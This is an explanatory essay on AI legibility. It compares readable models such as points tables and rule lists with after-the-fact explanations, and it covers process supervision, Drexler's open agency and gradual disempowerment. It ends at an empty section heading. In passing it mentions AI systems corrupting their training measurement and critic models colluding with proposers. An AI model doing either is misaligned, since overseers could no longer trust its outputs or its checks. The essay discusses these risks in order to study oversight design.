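# AI systems designed to be understood versus AI systems explained afterward

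## Two ways to make an AI system understandable

An AI system is legible when a competent person can follow how it reaches its outputs. Most powerful systems are not legible, and engineers have two broad ways to address this. They can build a system out of parts that people can read, such as short rules, simple formulas, or separate stages that pass each other plainly labelled data. Or they can build the most capable system they can and work out an explanation of it afterward. The debate over which is better developed around models that score borrowers and patients, and now extends to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

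Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of how engineers make them. Someone who writes ordinary software chooses each rule and can usually point to the line that produced a result. A neural network has no such line, because it computes its result through a long chain of arithmetic. The first layer receives numbers describing the input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights usually start out random. Training runs the network on one example after another and adjusts each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. The network ends up making good predictions, but nobody chose the final weights for a reason they could state.

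A neural network can be hard to understand even when nothing about it is secret. An engineer can print out every weight, but knowing that the weight between two units in the twelfth layer is 0.037 doesn't explain why an applicant was denied a loan. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025) says in *Methods Overview* that a human has no chance of following the exact path from input to output.

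### One loan, decided twice

Lending is a good test case because part of the industry deliberately chose readable models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs included a person's average account age, debt ratio, late payments and accounts in good standing. The table below is an invented points table of that kind, for a bank that lends to anyone who reaches 100 points.

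| | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts | under 2 years: 10 | 2 to 7 years: 25 | over 7 years: 40 |
| Debt as a share of credit limits | over 60%: 5 | 30% to 60%: 20 | under 30%: 35 |
| Late payments in two years | two or more: 0 | one: 25 | none: 45 |
| Accounts in good standing | none or one: 10 | two to four: 20 | five or more: 30 |

An applicant has accounts averaging four years old, owes $4,500 against limits of $10,000, has paid late once and holds three accounts in good standing. That makes 25 + 20 + 25 + 20 = 90 points, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can check the sum by hand and see that having no late payment would have raised the total to 110 and changed the decision.

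The points come from a formula. Logistic regression sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the estimated probability of repayment, each x is 1 if the applicant falls in a particular band and 0 otherwise, and training chooses the b's. Because the effects simply add up on this scale, the bank can convert each b into a round number of points. Suppose 20 points stand for a doubling of the odds of repayment. One late payment, which costs 20 points, then halves the odds. If the cutoff of 100 stands for odds of 20 to 1, the applicant's 90 points stand for about 14 to 1.

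Now suppose the bank replaces the table with a large network trained on customers' full transaction histories. For the same applicant, the network estimates a 0.91 probability of repayment. The bank requires 0.95, so it again refuses the loan. The probability alone would explain the refusal poorly, so the bank adds a second program that generates reasons. The refusal letter cites a late payment and a high debt ratio, and the applicant could have received the same letter when the bank used the table.

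### What separates the two letters

The table is legible by design because the parts people read are the parts that produce the output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for this: the readable components must be part of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. The table passes, since this applicant gets the loan if a clerk changes the 25 in the late-payment row to 45. The network's letter fails because the network still returns 0.91 after the clerk rewrites the reasons in it.

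Those reasons are an after-the-fact explanation, an account of an already trained system that comes from a separate method or from the system itself. Such an explanation can still be faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computed and so predicts what happens when someone changes the system or its input. The bank can test the letter by deleting the late payment from the applicant's record and running the network again. If the output rises above 0.95, the letter has passed one test. If it stays at 0.91 but jumps when the bank alters the list of shops where the applicant buys groceries, the letter was wrong about what mattered.

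Reading the letter more carefully would not have exposed the error. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way a system works, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge takes the explanation of a reoffending score to be the model's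 real reasoning.

They are nearly as critical of models designed to be readable, and think the claim that a model is readable should be verified like any other. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh the words of its input against each other, as a built-in explanation, until tests in 2019 cast doubt on it. They also want people to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies, so there will always be some inputs where it won't match the model. The bank's letters, for example, might be dependable for salaried applicants but poor for the self-employed.

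The line between the two approaches is also less sharp than the loan example suggests. Molnar notes that even logistic regression needs some processing afterward before its coefficients mean much to a reader. Some designs route most of a prediction through readable concepts but send the rest through an unreadable side channel to maintain performance. Gao and colleagues still count these as legible by design, though to a lesser degree.

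### Three things "understandable" can mean

Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and split the idea into three.

A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can step through every calculation in reasonable time. The points table takes four lookups and three additions. Whether a model is simulatable depends more on its size than its type. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, might have 10,000 endpoints but need only about fourteen questions to reach a decision on any one loan. A person could therefore follow each decision without being able to hold the whole tree in mind.

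A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning of its own. The late-payment row in the bank's table has one, but a row labelled "composite factor 17" would not, even in a short table. Plain labels can still mislead, because the weight on one input can depend on which others the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link flu vaccination to higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The points for old accounts could shift in the same way if the bank added the applicant's age.

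Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, which is useful to a bank that refits its table every quarter. Deep learning offers no such guarantee. All three terms are still in use, but the meaning of algorithmic transparency has shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. Taken literally, that definition covers any network with published weights, including those nobody can follow, so Lipton's is more useful.

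Lipton concluded that simple kinds of model are not automatically understandable. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the simulation test, and one that needs heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's performance fails the decomposability test. People fail all three tests, and a loan officer who gives reasons is explaining the decision after the fact. Such explanations can mislead, and Lipton points to college admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" has often hidden discrimination. But after-the-fact explanations don't require giving up any predictive performance, which is a large advantage.

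The distinctions help with a current dispute about whether neurons, the individual units inside a network, mix unrelated concepts. Researchers long believed that they do. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was mostly a misreading. By Cammarata's rough estimate, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

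If that holds up, large networks are much more decomposable than almost anyone thought, but that doesn't make them simulatable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each part may have a readable label, but there are more parts to follow as the models get larger.

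### From one model to a whole institution

The discussion so far concerns a single model, but a lender may use several: one to read the applicant's bank statements, another to look for fraud, a third to score the application and a fourth to draft the letter. Such a system can be hard to understand even if the scoring model is easy to understand. If the first model reads a $450 debt as $4,500, staff can follow the points table's calculation, but nothing in the table will show that the debt is wrong. If every model passes on its results in named fields that staff can check, they can trace a bad decision to the model that caused it, even when they cannot see how that model works.

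The bank also has to decide where to set the cutoff, which districts see its advertising, how much to lend in total, and who hears appeals. If AI systems make those choices, every refusal could come with a correct calculation even though no person could explain why the bank had stopped lending to half a city.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this level deserves concern. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, they say, and people keep them that way both explicitly and implicitly. Explicit influence includes voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Implicit influence, which they think matters more, comes from institutions' need for human workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which limits how far institutions can stray from what those people will tolerate. Roughly 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor.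 If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that delegates. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits starts to resemble an oil state, which depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Since firms lobby states and both shape culture, a failure in one spreads to the others. This drift can happen even if every AI system does its job as specified and none seizes power.

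Understanding matters because people cannot correct an institution they cannot follow. The public can question a human official, but the same authors expect that AI decision-making in a bureaucracy may be too complex for meaningful human review, or that the review will itself depend on more AI. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could come to suit machines better than human readers, until citizens need an AI to tell them what the rules are. One remedy they list is to require that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable to people, so that humans can still understand law, institutions and science for themselves.

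The argument relies on incentives and historical parallels rather than measurements, and the authors treat measuring human influence as an open research problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if the argument is right, legibility helps people vote, sue and complain effectively, which is the explicit route, but does not make a state need its citizens' work again.

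People can keep their influence over AI without everyone understanding everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines meaningful agency as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Lipton had similarly argued that explanations for individuals should give clear reasoning based on claims that can be proved false, and a way to get the decision changed if they are. The refused applicant needs to be able to say "that payment was not late" and have the total corrected, but does not need to know how logistic regression works.

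### Three views and what divides them

One view is that AI systems should be designed to be understood. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that high-stakes decisions call for models people can interpret from the start. Another view is that developers should build the most capable system and put their effort into methods for finding out what it does. A third view is that legibility will last only where it requires little or no sacrifice, because general methods with more data and computing power keep outperforming structure that people engineer for their own comprehension. Many researchers combine these views. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), for example, argues that interpretability should shape how developers build models, alongside training and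 testing that work on behavior alone.

Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable system. The network may identify good borrowers whom the table would reject, and nobody can say what legibility is worth without knowing how many. Gao and colleagues describe the old trade-off in language tasks as severe but believe newer designs have eased it. People also disagree about whether readable parts bring understanding, since someone can check a sum of 90 points and still have no idea why 25 was the right number for one late payment. Even if the table is clear, the bank's staff may never read it. And if a rival lends more profitably with the network, a bank with no legal duty to keep the table has to decide how long it can afford to keep using it.

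## The case for using simple, readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for building models that people can read. She is mainly concerned with decisions that can badly harm someone, such as those about bail, loans and medical treatment. She argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, and that most of these decisions don't need an opaque model because a simple one predicts just as well. The claim about accuracy matters more, because if readable models were much less accurate, a hospital might reasonably accept a flawed explanation to get better diagnoses.

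### Why an explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first and is easier to read. Suppose the bank in the earlier example writes rules that imitate its network. If the rules matched the network for every possible applicant, the bank could lend by the rules alone. If it still needs the network, the rules must differ from it for some applicants. Suppose they match it 90% of the time. Rudin argues that people who cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10% have no basis for trusting the explanation or the network.

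Even if the bank ran both models on each applicant and withheld the explanation whenever they disagreed, the explanation could still be wrong, because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But ProPublica's model gave every factor a straight-line effect, and COMPAS doesn't seem to work that way. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, including race could have helped the imitation match COMPAS even if COMPAS never used race.

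### Three rules against more than 130 questions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a readable model could predict as well as COMPAS. They took the records of 6,907 people who had received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and tried to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimizes

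share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty for each rule. They set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule had to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. CORELS skips whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best list so far. It can therefore guarantee that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data. A typical result was:

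1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Rudin's 2019 article prints a nearly identical list with 21 to 23 as the second age band.

In ten rounds of testing on records held back from training, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by nearly two points between rounds, so the two were about equally accurate. But the list needs only age, sex and number of prior offenses, while COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, including whether a parent was ever in jail. If people mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers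 will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

Both methods are still wrong about one person in three. Both also wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest this may be because Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer criminal records. The researchers say people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see how it works, but they do not recommend that courts use these particular lists.

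COMPAS is also an imperfect example of an opaque model, because it is secret rather than complicated. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The rule lists also matched random forests, which is a better test of her claim because random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and are hard to follow even when public.

The bank's points table is a scoring system, another kind of readable model. Doctors have written hundreds of them. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, as in the loan example, tends to reduce accuracy, so newer algorithms search directly for the best whole-number points. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand before an algorithm helped. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more computing and expertise to build, but thinks this extra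 work is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes setting.

### Why a simple model is likely to exist

The tie with COMPAS could have been luck. Rudin's general argument starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that come close to the best one:

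Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

Here F is the collection of models being considered and θ is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 28% of the time.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set, the set of accurate models, must contain simple ones. Models are treated as points in a space, with those that make similar predictions close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance, then any ball of that radius lying wholly inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, which must be accurate because every model in the set is. The larger the set, the more separate balls fit inside it and the more simple models it must contain.

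Most of the argument depends on the assumption that a simple model can closely approximate a complex one. This is reasonable for loan records, where a small decision tree can approximate a larger one, but not for photographs, because no short list of rules about pixels comes close to a good image classifier. An analyst also cannot check that the theory's conditions hold, because the theory concerns error on future cases, which nobody can measure in advance. But Semenova and her co-authors suggest that if many different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

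On one set of loan data, readable models predicted defaults about as accurately as a neural network. The data came from a 2018 FICO contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it, because the organizers assumed that no readable model would be accurate enough. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared seven kinds of model on the contest data. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, and a readable model that adds up risk points was right 73.8% of the time. A decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72%. Scores varied by about two points between tests, so the comparison can't rule out a one-point advantage for either kind of model, and one point could be worth a lot to a large lender.

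These models relied on different information. Scrambling the figures for how much available credit each person had used raised the logistic regression's error measure by 23%, but made no difference to the model that adds up risk points. Reading one accurate model therefore shows how that model makes its predictions, but the factors it uses may not be what causes people to default.

A large Rashomon set also means that equally good models can disagree about individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) treats this as a source of arbitrary predictions in criminal justice. In the CORELS results, for example, the algorithm produced the list above or one much like it in seven of the ten rounds, but in the other three it added a rule predicting a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. A 24-year-old defendant with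 two prior offenses would get opposite predictions depending on which records the algorithm trained on, and could not tell from reading either list that the other existed.

### Why noisy data favor simple models

Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on chance events, such as whether they find a job. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of randomness, or noise, leads analysts to simple models. Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable, so a complicated model that does well on its training data is more likely to do poorly on new data. Analysts who see this in testing switch to a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class are close to the best, which makes it likely that an even simpler one will do. Semenova and colleagues confirmed the pattern for that last step on 19 datasets,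 but acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets (the sets of models close to the best) rests mostly on experiments.

A later theorem says how much simpler the best model should become. In 2024, Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, considered data in which each yes-or-no outcome has the same probability ρ of being flipped, with ρ below one half. Suppose a model's error rate on the clean data is L. On the noisy data, it is wrong when it was wrong before and the outcome didn't flip, or when it was right before and the outcome did. Its new error rate is

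(1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

When noise flips a fraction ρ of the outcomes, it multiplies every difference in accuracy between models by 1 − 2ρ, while the penalty λ for each rule stays the same. Choosing the best model on noisy data is therefore the same as choosing it on clean data with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ). If a quarter of the outcomes flip, the penalty doubles, and a rule that had to reduce error by half a percentage point to justify its inclusion must now reduce it by a full point.

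In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says such results hold "under very general conditions", but this theorem is narrower. It assumes that noise affects everyone equally and that the analyst penalizes complexity. Without that penalty (λ = 0), noise changes nothing. Analysts penalize complexity largely because a complicated model can memorize chance patterns in a small dataset, so a firm with far more data can use a lower penalty. The theorem also allows the simpler model to fit the clean data less well. It explains why analysts with limited, noisy records end up with simple models, but it doesn't prove that a richer dataset would add nothing.

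Results on real data support Rudin more strongly than the theorem does. On eight standard datasets about reoffending and credit, Boner and colleagues found that decision trees with four to ten endpoints matched the accuracy of black boxes.

### The New York power grid

Rudin came to this view while helping the utility Con Edison decide which parts of New York's power grid to repair. The records included barely readable trouble tickets and cable data going back to the 1880s. She told AIhub that her first attempt, with a black box, was "a disaster" and recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could see what they were doing and point out mistakes in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes.

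In her 2019 article, she reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% as long as the data stayed fixed. The large gains came from correcting the data. The engineers could correct the errors only after they had a model they could criticize, which shows how readability can improve accuracy. But better data would presumably have helped a black box too, so the project doesn't show that simple models are inherently more accurate.

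### Images, sound and language

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) separates noisy problems from problems where the input determines the answer. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after release, whereas a photograph is enough to determine whether it contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in the second group, accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both, and does not claim that short rule lists can do everything.

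For images, she proposes making part of the network readable. She and her colleagues built a bird classifier that learns typical parts of each species, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It compares patches of a new photograph with these stored examples and adds up the similarities to choose a species. The classifier is readable by design because these comparisons produce its answer, and it was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. It is still much less readable than a rule list. A person can see which throat the network matched, but nobody can read the learned measure of similarity behind the match. Concept bottlenecks are a related approach, in which a model first predicts named concepts and then uses them to make its final prediction.

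Rudin's laboratory has applied similar ideas to other raw signals. SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024) describes networks that analyze brain and heart signals and show how they reach their results. Rudin also told AIhub about work with radiologists that found a kind of asymmetry between the breasts that can predict cancer years in advance, and about a project on readable AI-generated music that composers could work with. None of these projects is a readable speech recognizer. In the same interview, she said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable" because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

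Language also makes it harder to use noise as the test for whether a simple model is enough. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which is a noisy task by Rudin's definition because many different words can follow the same sentence. Very large models still do it far better than small ones. Whether a simple model is enough seems to depend on whether the data contain enough detectable patterns for a complicated model to help, and whether a simple model can capture those patterns. Rudin's conditions often hold for a few dozen columns of data about a borrower, but they don't hold for a large collection of text.

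### Whether a partial explanation is good enough

Defenders of after-the-fact explanation reply that an explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) accepts that no single explanation holds up everywhere, but proves that as an explanation gets closer to the truth, a model built with its guidance gets closer to the best possible one. This helps developers, who can test the resulting model, more than it helps a defendant who needs to know whether the reasons given in their case are correct.

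The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. Some explanations are much narrower. For example, "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a network that nobody understands, and the bank can confirm it by running the network again with the lower debt.

Rudin finds it inadequate, for serious decisions, to state the smallest change that would reverse the outcome. That change differs from person to person, and knowing it doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give a fact the model never saw, such as the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS leaves out. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) make a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. They compare them to a real estate agent who says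 that a house's price came from its roof and backyard but doesn't say how. They add that when an explanation looks wrong, staff cannot easily tell whether the fault is in the explanation or the model, so they have to troubleshoot both.

One of Rudin's own examples supports explaining models afterward. Researchers found that a network reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images and identified the type of machine. Rudin writes that a readable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the problem. An explanation that is right most of the time can help developers find such a fault, even if it is too unreliable to justify a prison sentence.

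Rudin argues that an organization shouldn't settle for a partial explanation when an equally accurate readable model exists, and she has proposed making that a legal rule for some high-stakes decisions. She doesn't object to black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a scan. Her approach works well for bail and credit scoring, where researchers have found equally accurate readable models. Nobody has yet built a readable model that can do what a chatbot does, so people who want to understand chatbots have to make do with partial explanations.

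## The case for assembling capable systems from readable parts

A chatbot can still be one part of a system that people can follow, just as the lender's staff could check what each of its models passed to the next. Several research groups have proposed building very capable AI by giving each opaque model a limited job and having it pass on a readable result. They differ on how small the jobs should be and on whether people, other AI systems or mathematical proofs should check the results.

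### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the nonprofit Ought argued for assembling capable systems from readable parts in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). Developers usually train a neural network on outcomes, adjusting it until its final results score well. But people trust many things because each step behind them makes sense. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the modules it was built from and the plan for deploying it.

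Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to base trust in AI on the steps it takes rather than on its results. Some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects in thirty years, have outcomes that come too late to learn from. And for a capable system trained to get high scores, the easiest way to get them may be to corrupt the measurement. If every component does a short task that people can judge directly, developers need neither the distant outcome nor a single score. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses that term for breaking a reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones.

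Suppose a city council wants to reduce traffic and asks whether to make its buses free. It would pay up to $10 for each car trip removed. A system of this kind might leave the following record. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Sub-question | Answer | Evidence shown to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much fare revenue would the city lose in a year? | $18 million | City budget: 20 million rides at an average of 90 cents |
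| 2 | How many more rides would people take? | 6 million | Trial in a similar city: rides rose 30% |
| 3 | What share of the new rides would replace car trips? | 45% | Rider survey: 45% would have walked, 15% would have driven |
| 4 | How many car trips would disappear? | 2.7 million | 45% of 6 million |
| 5 | What would each one cost? | $6.67 | $18 million divided by 2.7 million |

The answer seems to favor free buses. A reviewer who compares the third answer with its evidence will see that the model copied the figure for walkers. The reviewer can change 45% to 15% and rerun the last two steps without knowing why the model misread the survey. The corrected estimate is that free buses would remove only 900,000 car trips, at a cost of $20 each, so the council should look for a cheaper plan.

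The correction works because step 5 receives only the earlier answers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the reasoning a single model writes before it answers, which the model may not have used. When a separate model call receives the written steps and nothing else that would let it solve the problem, the steps must have contributed to the answer.

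The record is less helpful when a relevant question was never asked. For example, six million extra rides might require more buses and drivers, but no step covers that cost.

### What happened when Ought tried it

Ought (2020) first tested the idea on people. One expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. At the best settings, this method judged 69% of 49 claims correctly, compared with 55% when judges saw only the claim. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and some other settings did no better than 55%.

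The mistakes are more informative than the averages. At one intermediate setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. The supporting points showed that the film was political and that the critic was glad it was spreading, but not that the critic was glad because of its politics. The critic was in fact praising the film's artistic treatment of history.

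Results with language models were better. Reppert and colleagues, also at Ought, started with a two-stage program that answered questions about scientific papers. One model picked the most relevant paragraph, and another answered from it. The program was right 53% of the time about how well patients in a trial had kept to their treatment. Its most common error was to report that the paper didn't mention the subject when it did. The researchers checked the record of each run and found that all 51 of these errors came from the first stage, which had picked the wrong paragraph. After they changed that stage to pass on several paragraphs and gave the second stage examples of good answers, accuracy rose to 70%. The same design raised accuracy on questions about language-processing research from 38% to 69%.

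The researchers also learned from the records that some of their beliefs about the program were wrong. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, they built one branch that copied their own reasoning by listing the groups of patients and checking whether any group got a placebo. Another branch judged from each paragraph whether the trial had used one, then combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but almost all of the gain came from the second branch. A short list of keyword rules reached 94%, which fits Rudin's argument for simple models, but the rules correctly described the placebo only 10% of the time, compared with 65% for the full program.

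These tests were small, with as few as 20 trials in the placebo description task. The programs helped mostly by working around the models' trouble with long documents. Newer models can process a whole paper at once, so splitting probably improves accuracy less on such questions today.

Ought has largely wound down. In 2023 it sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a company that grew out of Ought's research assistant, and most of its staff moved there. In May 2026 Elicit released a version of its literature review tool that logs every search, gives a reason and a supporting quotation for each study it excludes, and links each extracted figure to its source. Bianchi and Vogt (2025) concluded that people need to double-check the data Elicit extracts, especially on what a treatment was and how well it worked. The idea has also spread to training. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes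 that it now also goes by the name MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), in which an overseer rewards each step for looking wise at the time, regardless of its later results.

### Twenty steps at 98%

The main technical objection is that errors accumulate. If a task takes twenty steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and one mistake anywhere ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer is

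0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

provided the errors are independent. To be right 95% of the time overall, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

EleutherAI, a research group, found that the language model GPT-3's accuracy on nested arithmetic fell faster than a fixed error rate would predict, because the individual steps became less reliable as the problems grew. Working one operation at a time, the model solved 66% of the simplest problems, 39% with one more level of nesting and 17% with two more. Splitting the problems into steps still helped a great deal, since GPT-3 solved only 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly. Today's models would solve these problems easily, but a long enough chain of harder steps poses the same difficulty.

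Defenders reply that people can check visible steps and fix them. If a reviewer catches and fixes half the errors in the twenty-step task, each step is effectively 99% reliable and the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. If the reviewer catches nine in ten, it succeeds 96% of the time. Designers can also structure a task so that one mistake doesn't matter, as Reppert and colleagues did when they asked the placebo question about every paragraph.

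So the reply depends on how many errors reviewers catch, and Ought's experience with that is mixed. In 2018 it ran a relay in which programmers each worked on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to a stranger. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code survived a chain of 41 people. They could all see the line, but ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program around it. Many of the chains were short and the players were new to the format, so the low success rate doesn't prove much about splitting work in general. But the surviving bug shows that readers can miss a visible error if they need the whole context to recognize it.

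Some errors don't show up in the record that a reviewer reads. Elicit reports that a single AI search finds 95% of the studies that belong in a review, that its abstract screening keeps 97% of relevant studies, and that its full-text screening keeps 99.5%. If the losses are independent, about 92% get through all three stages. Elicit records why it excluded a study, so a reviewer can restore one that was wrongly excluded. Studies that the search never found aren't in the record, which is one argument for running several different searches, as Elicit now allows.

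### Separate systems to propose, criticize and act

Ought's steps are small enough for one person to check. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed dividing AI into much larger pieces. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that AI able to do everything could be a growing collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would have a defined task, such as translating a text, designing a chip or testing software. He called this comprehensive AI services, and thought that AI was already developing this way and that the model could extend to superhuman ability. People could see what each service was for and what it produced, but they might have no idea how it worked inside because, as Ought points out, developers would still train each service on outcomes.

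Drexler later applied the same thinking to plans. In *The Open Agency Model*, some AI systems propose several plans, others criticize them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out within limits on time and money. His everyday example is travel software that suggests trips and then makes only the bookings the traveler approves. For the council, one model might propose free buses and another a parking charge, and a third would look for faults in both. The system that changed the fares would have no authority over anything else.

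This makes the plan readable before anyone acts on it, but other opaque models do much of the checking. A critic could ignore a flaw that benefits the proposer. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and that designers can prevent it. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* replied that collusion remains possible, and that developers could put time and budget limits on a single agent too. A more serious worry is that the hard thinking may not divide into separate tasks. If one component has to understand the whole problem to produce a good plan, that component is as difficult to control as the single agent the system was meant to replace.

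By 2026 parts of Drexler's picture were common practice. Many products passed work between specialized models and asked the user to approve actions. But the leading companies were putting most of their effort into general agents that both make plans and carry them out.

The London company Conjecture wanted to go further and build systems that reason the way people do. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Their components could be neural networks or ordinary code, as long as the steps were ones a person might take. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding why. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers label code that bypasses its safety checks. Because people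 would understand the rest, they could predict what the system could do and keep it within roughly human limits.

Readers complained that the proposal didn't explain how to build such systems. Conjecture said it was withholding technical details because other companies were racing toward more powerful AI, and it accepted that its own approach was slower. By August 2026, Conjecture was presenting cognitive emulation more modestly, as a way to automate business workflows with systems built from components, which used language models sparingly and trained them for specific tasks.

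### Checking plans against a model of the world

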